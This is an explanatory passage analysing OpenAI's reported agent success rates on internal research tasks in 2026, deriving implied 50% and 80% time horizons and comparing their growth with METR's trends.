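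OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks from the company's own research that its agents completed on their own. These tasks are less tidy than METR's. The last two rows of the next table are rough estimates from a logistic curve through the two measured shares, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
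|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the recent pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% estimate is much less certain, because 13 to 16 minutes is far below the task lengths in the data, but Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for flawed tasks and tool errors. He estimates that 80% horizons projected from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

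METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons on its own tasks, so real work may differ in some way. Many of the remaining failures may have little to do with a task's length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Unclear instructions or faulty tools could also make an agent fail at a ten-minute task almost as often as at an hour-long one. The 80% horizon would then stay flat until developers fixed those problems, while the 50% horizon kept growing.
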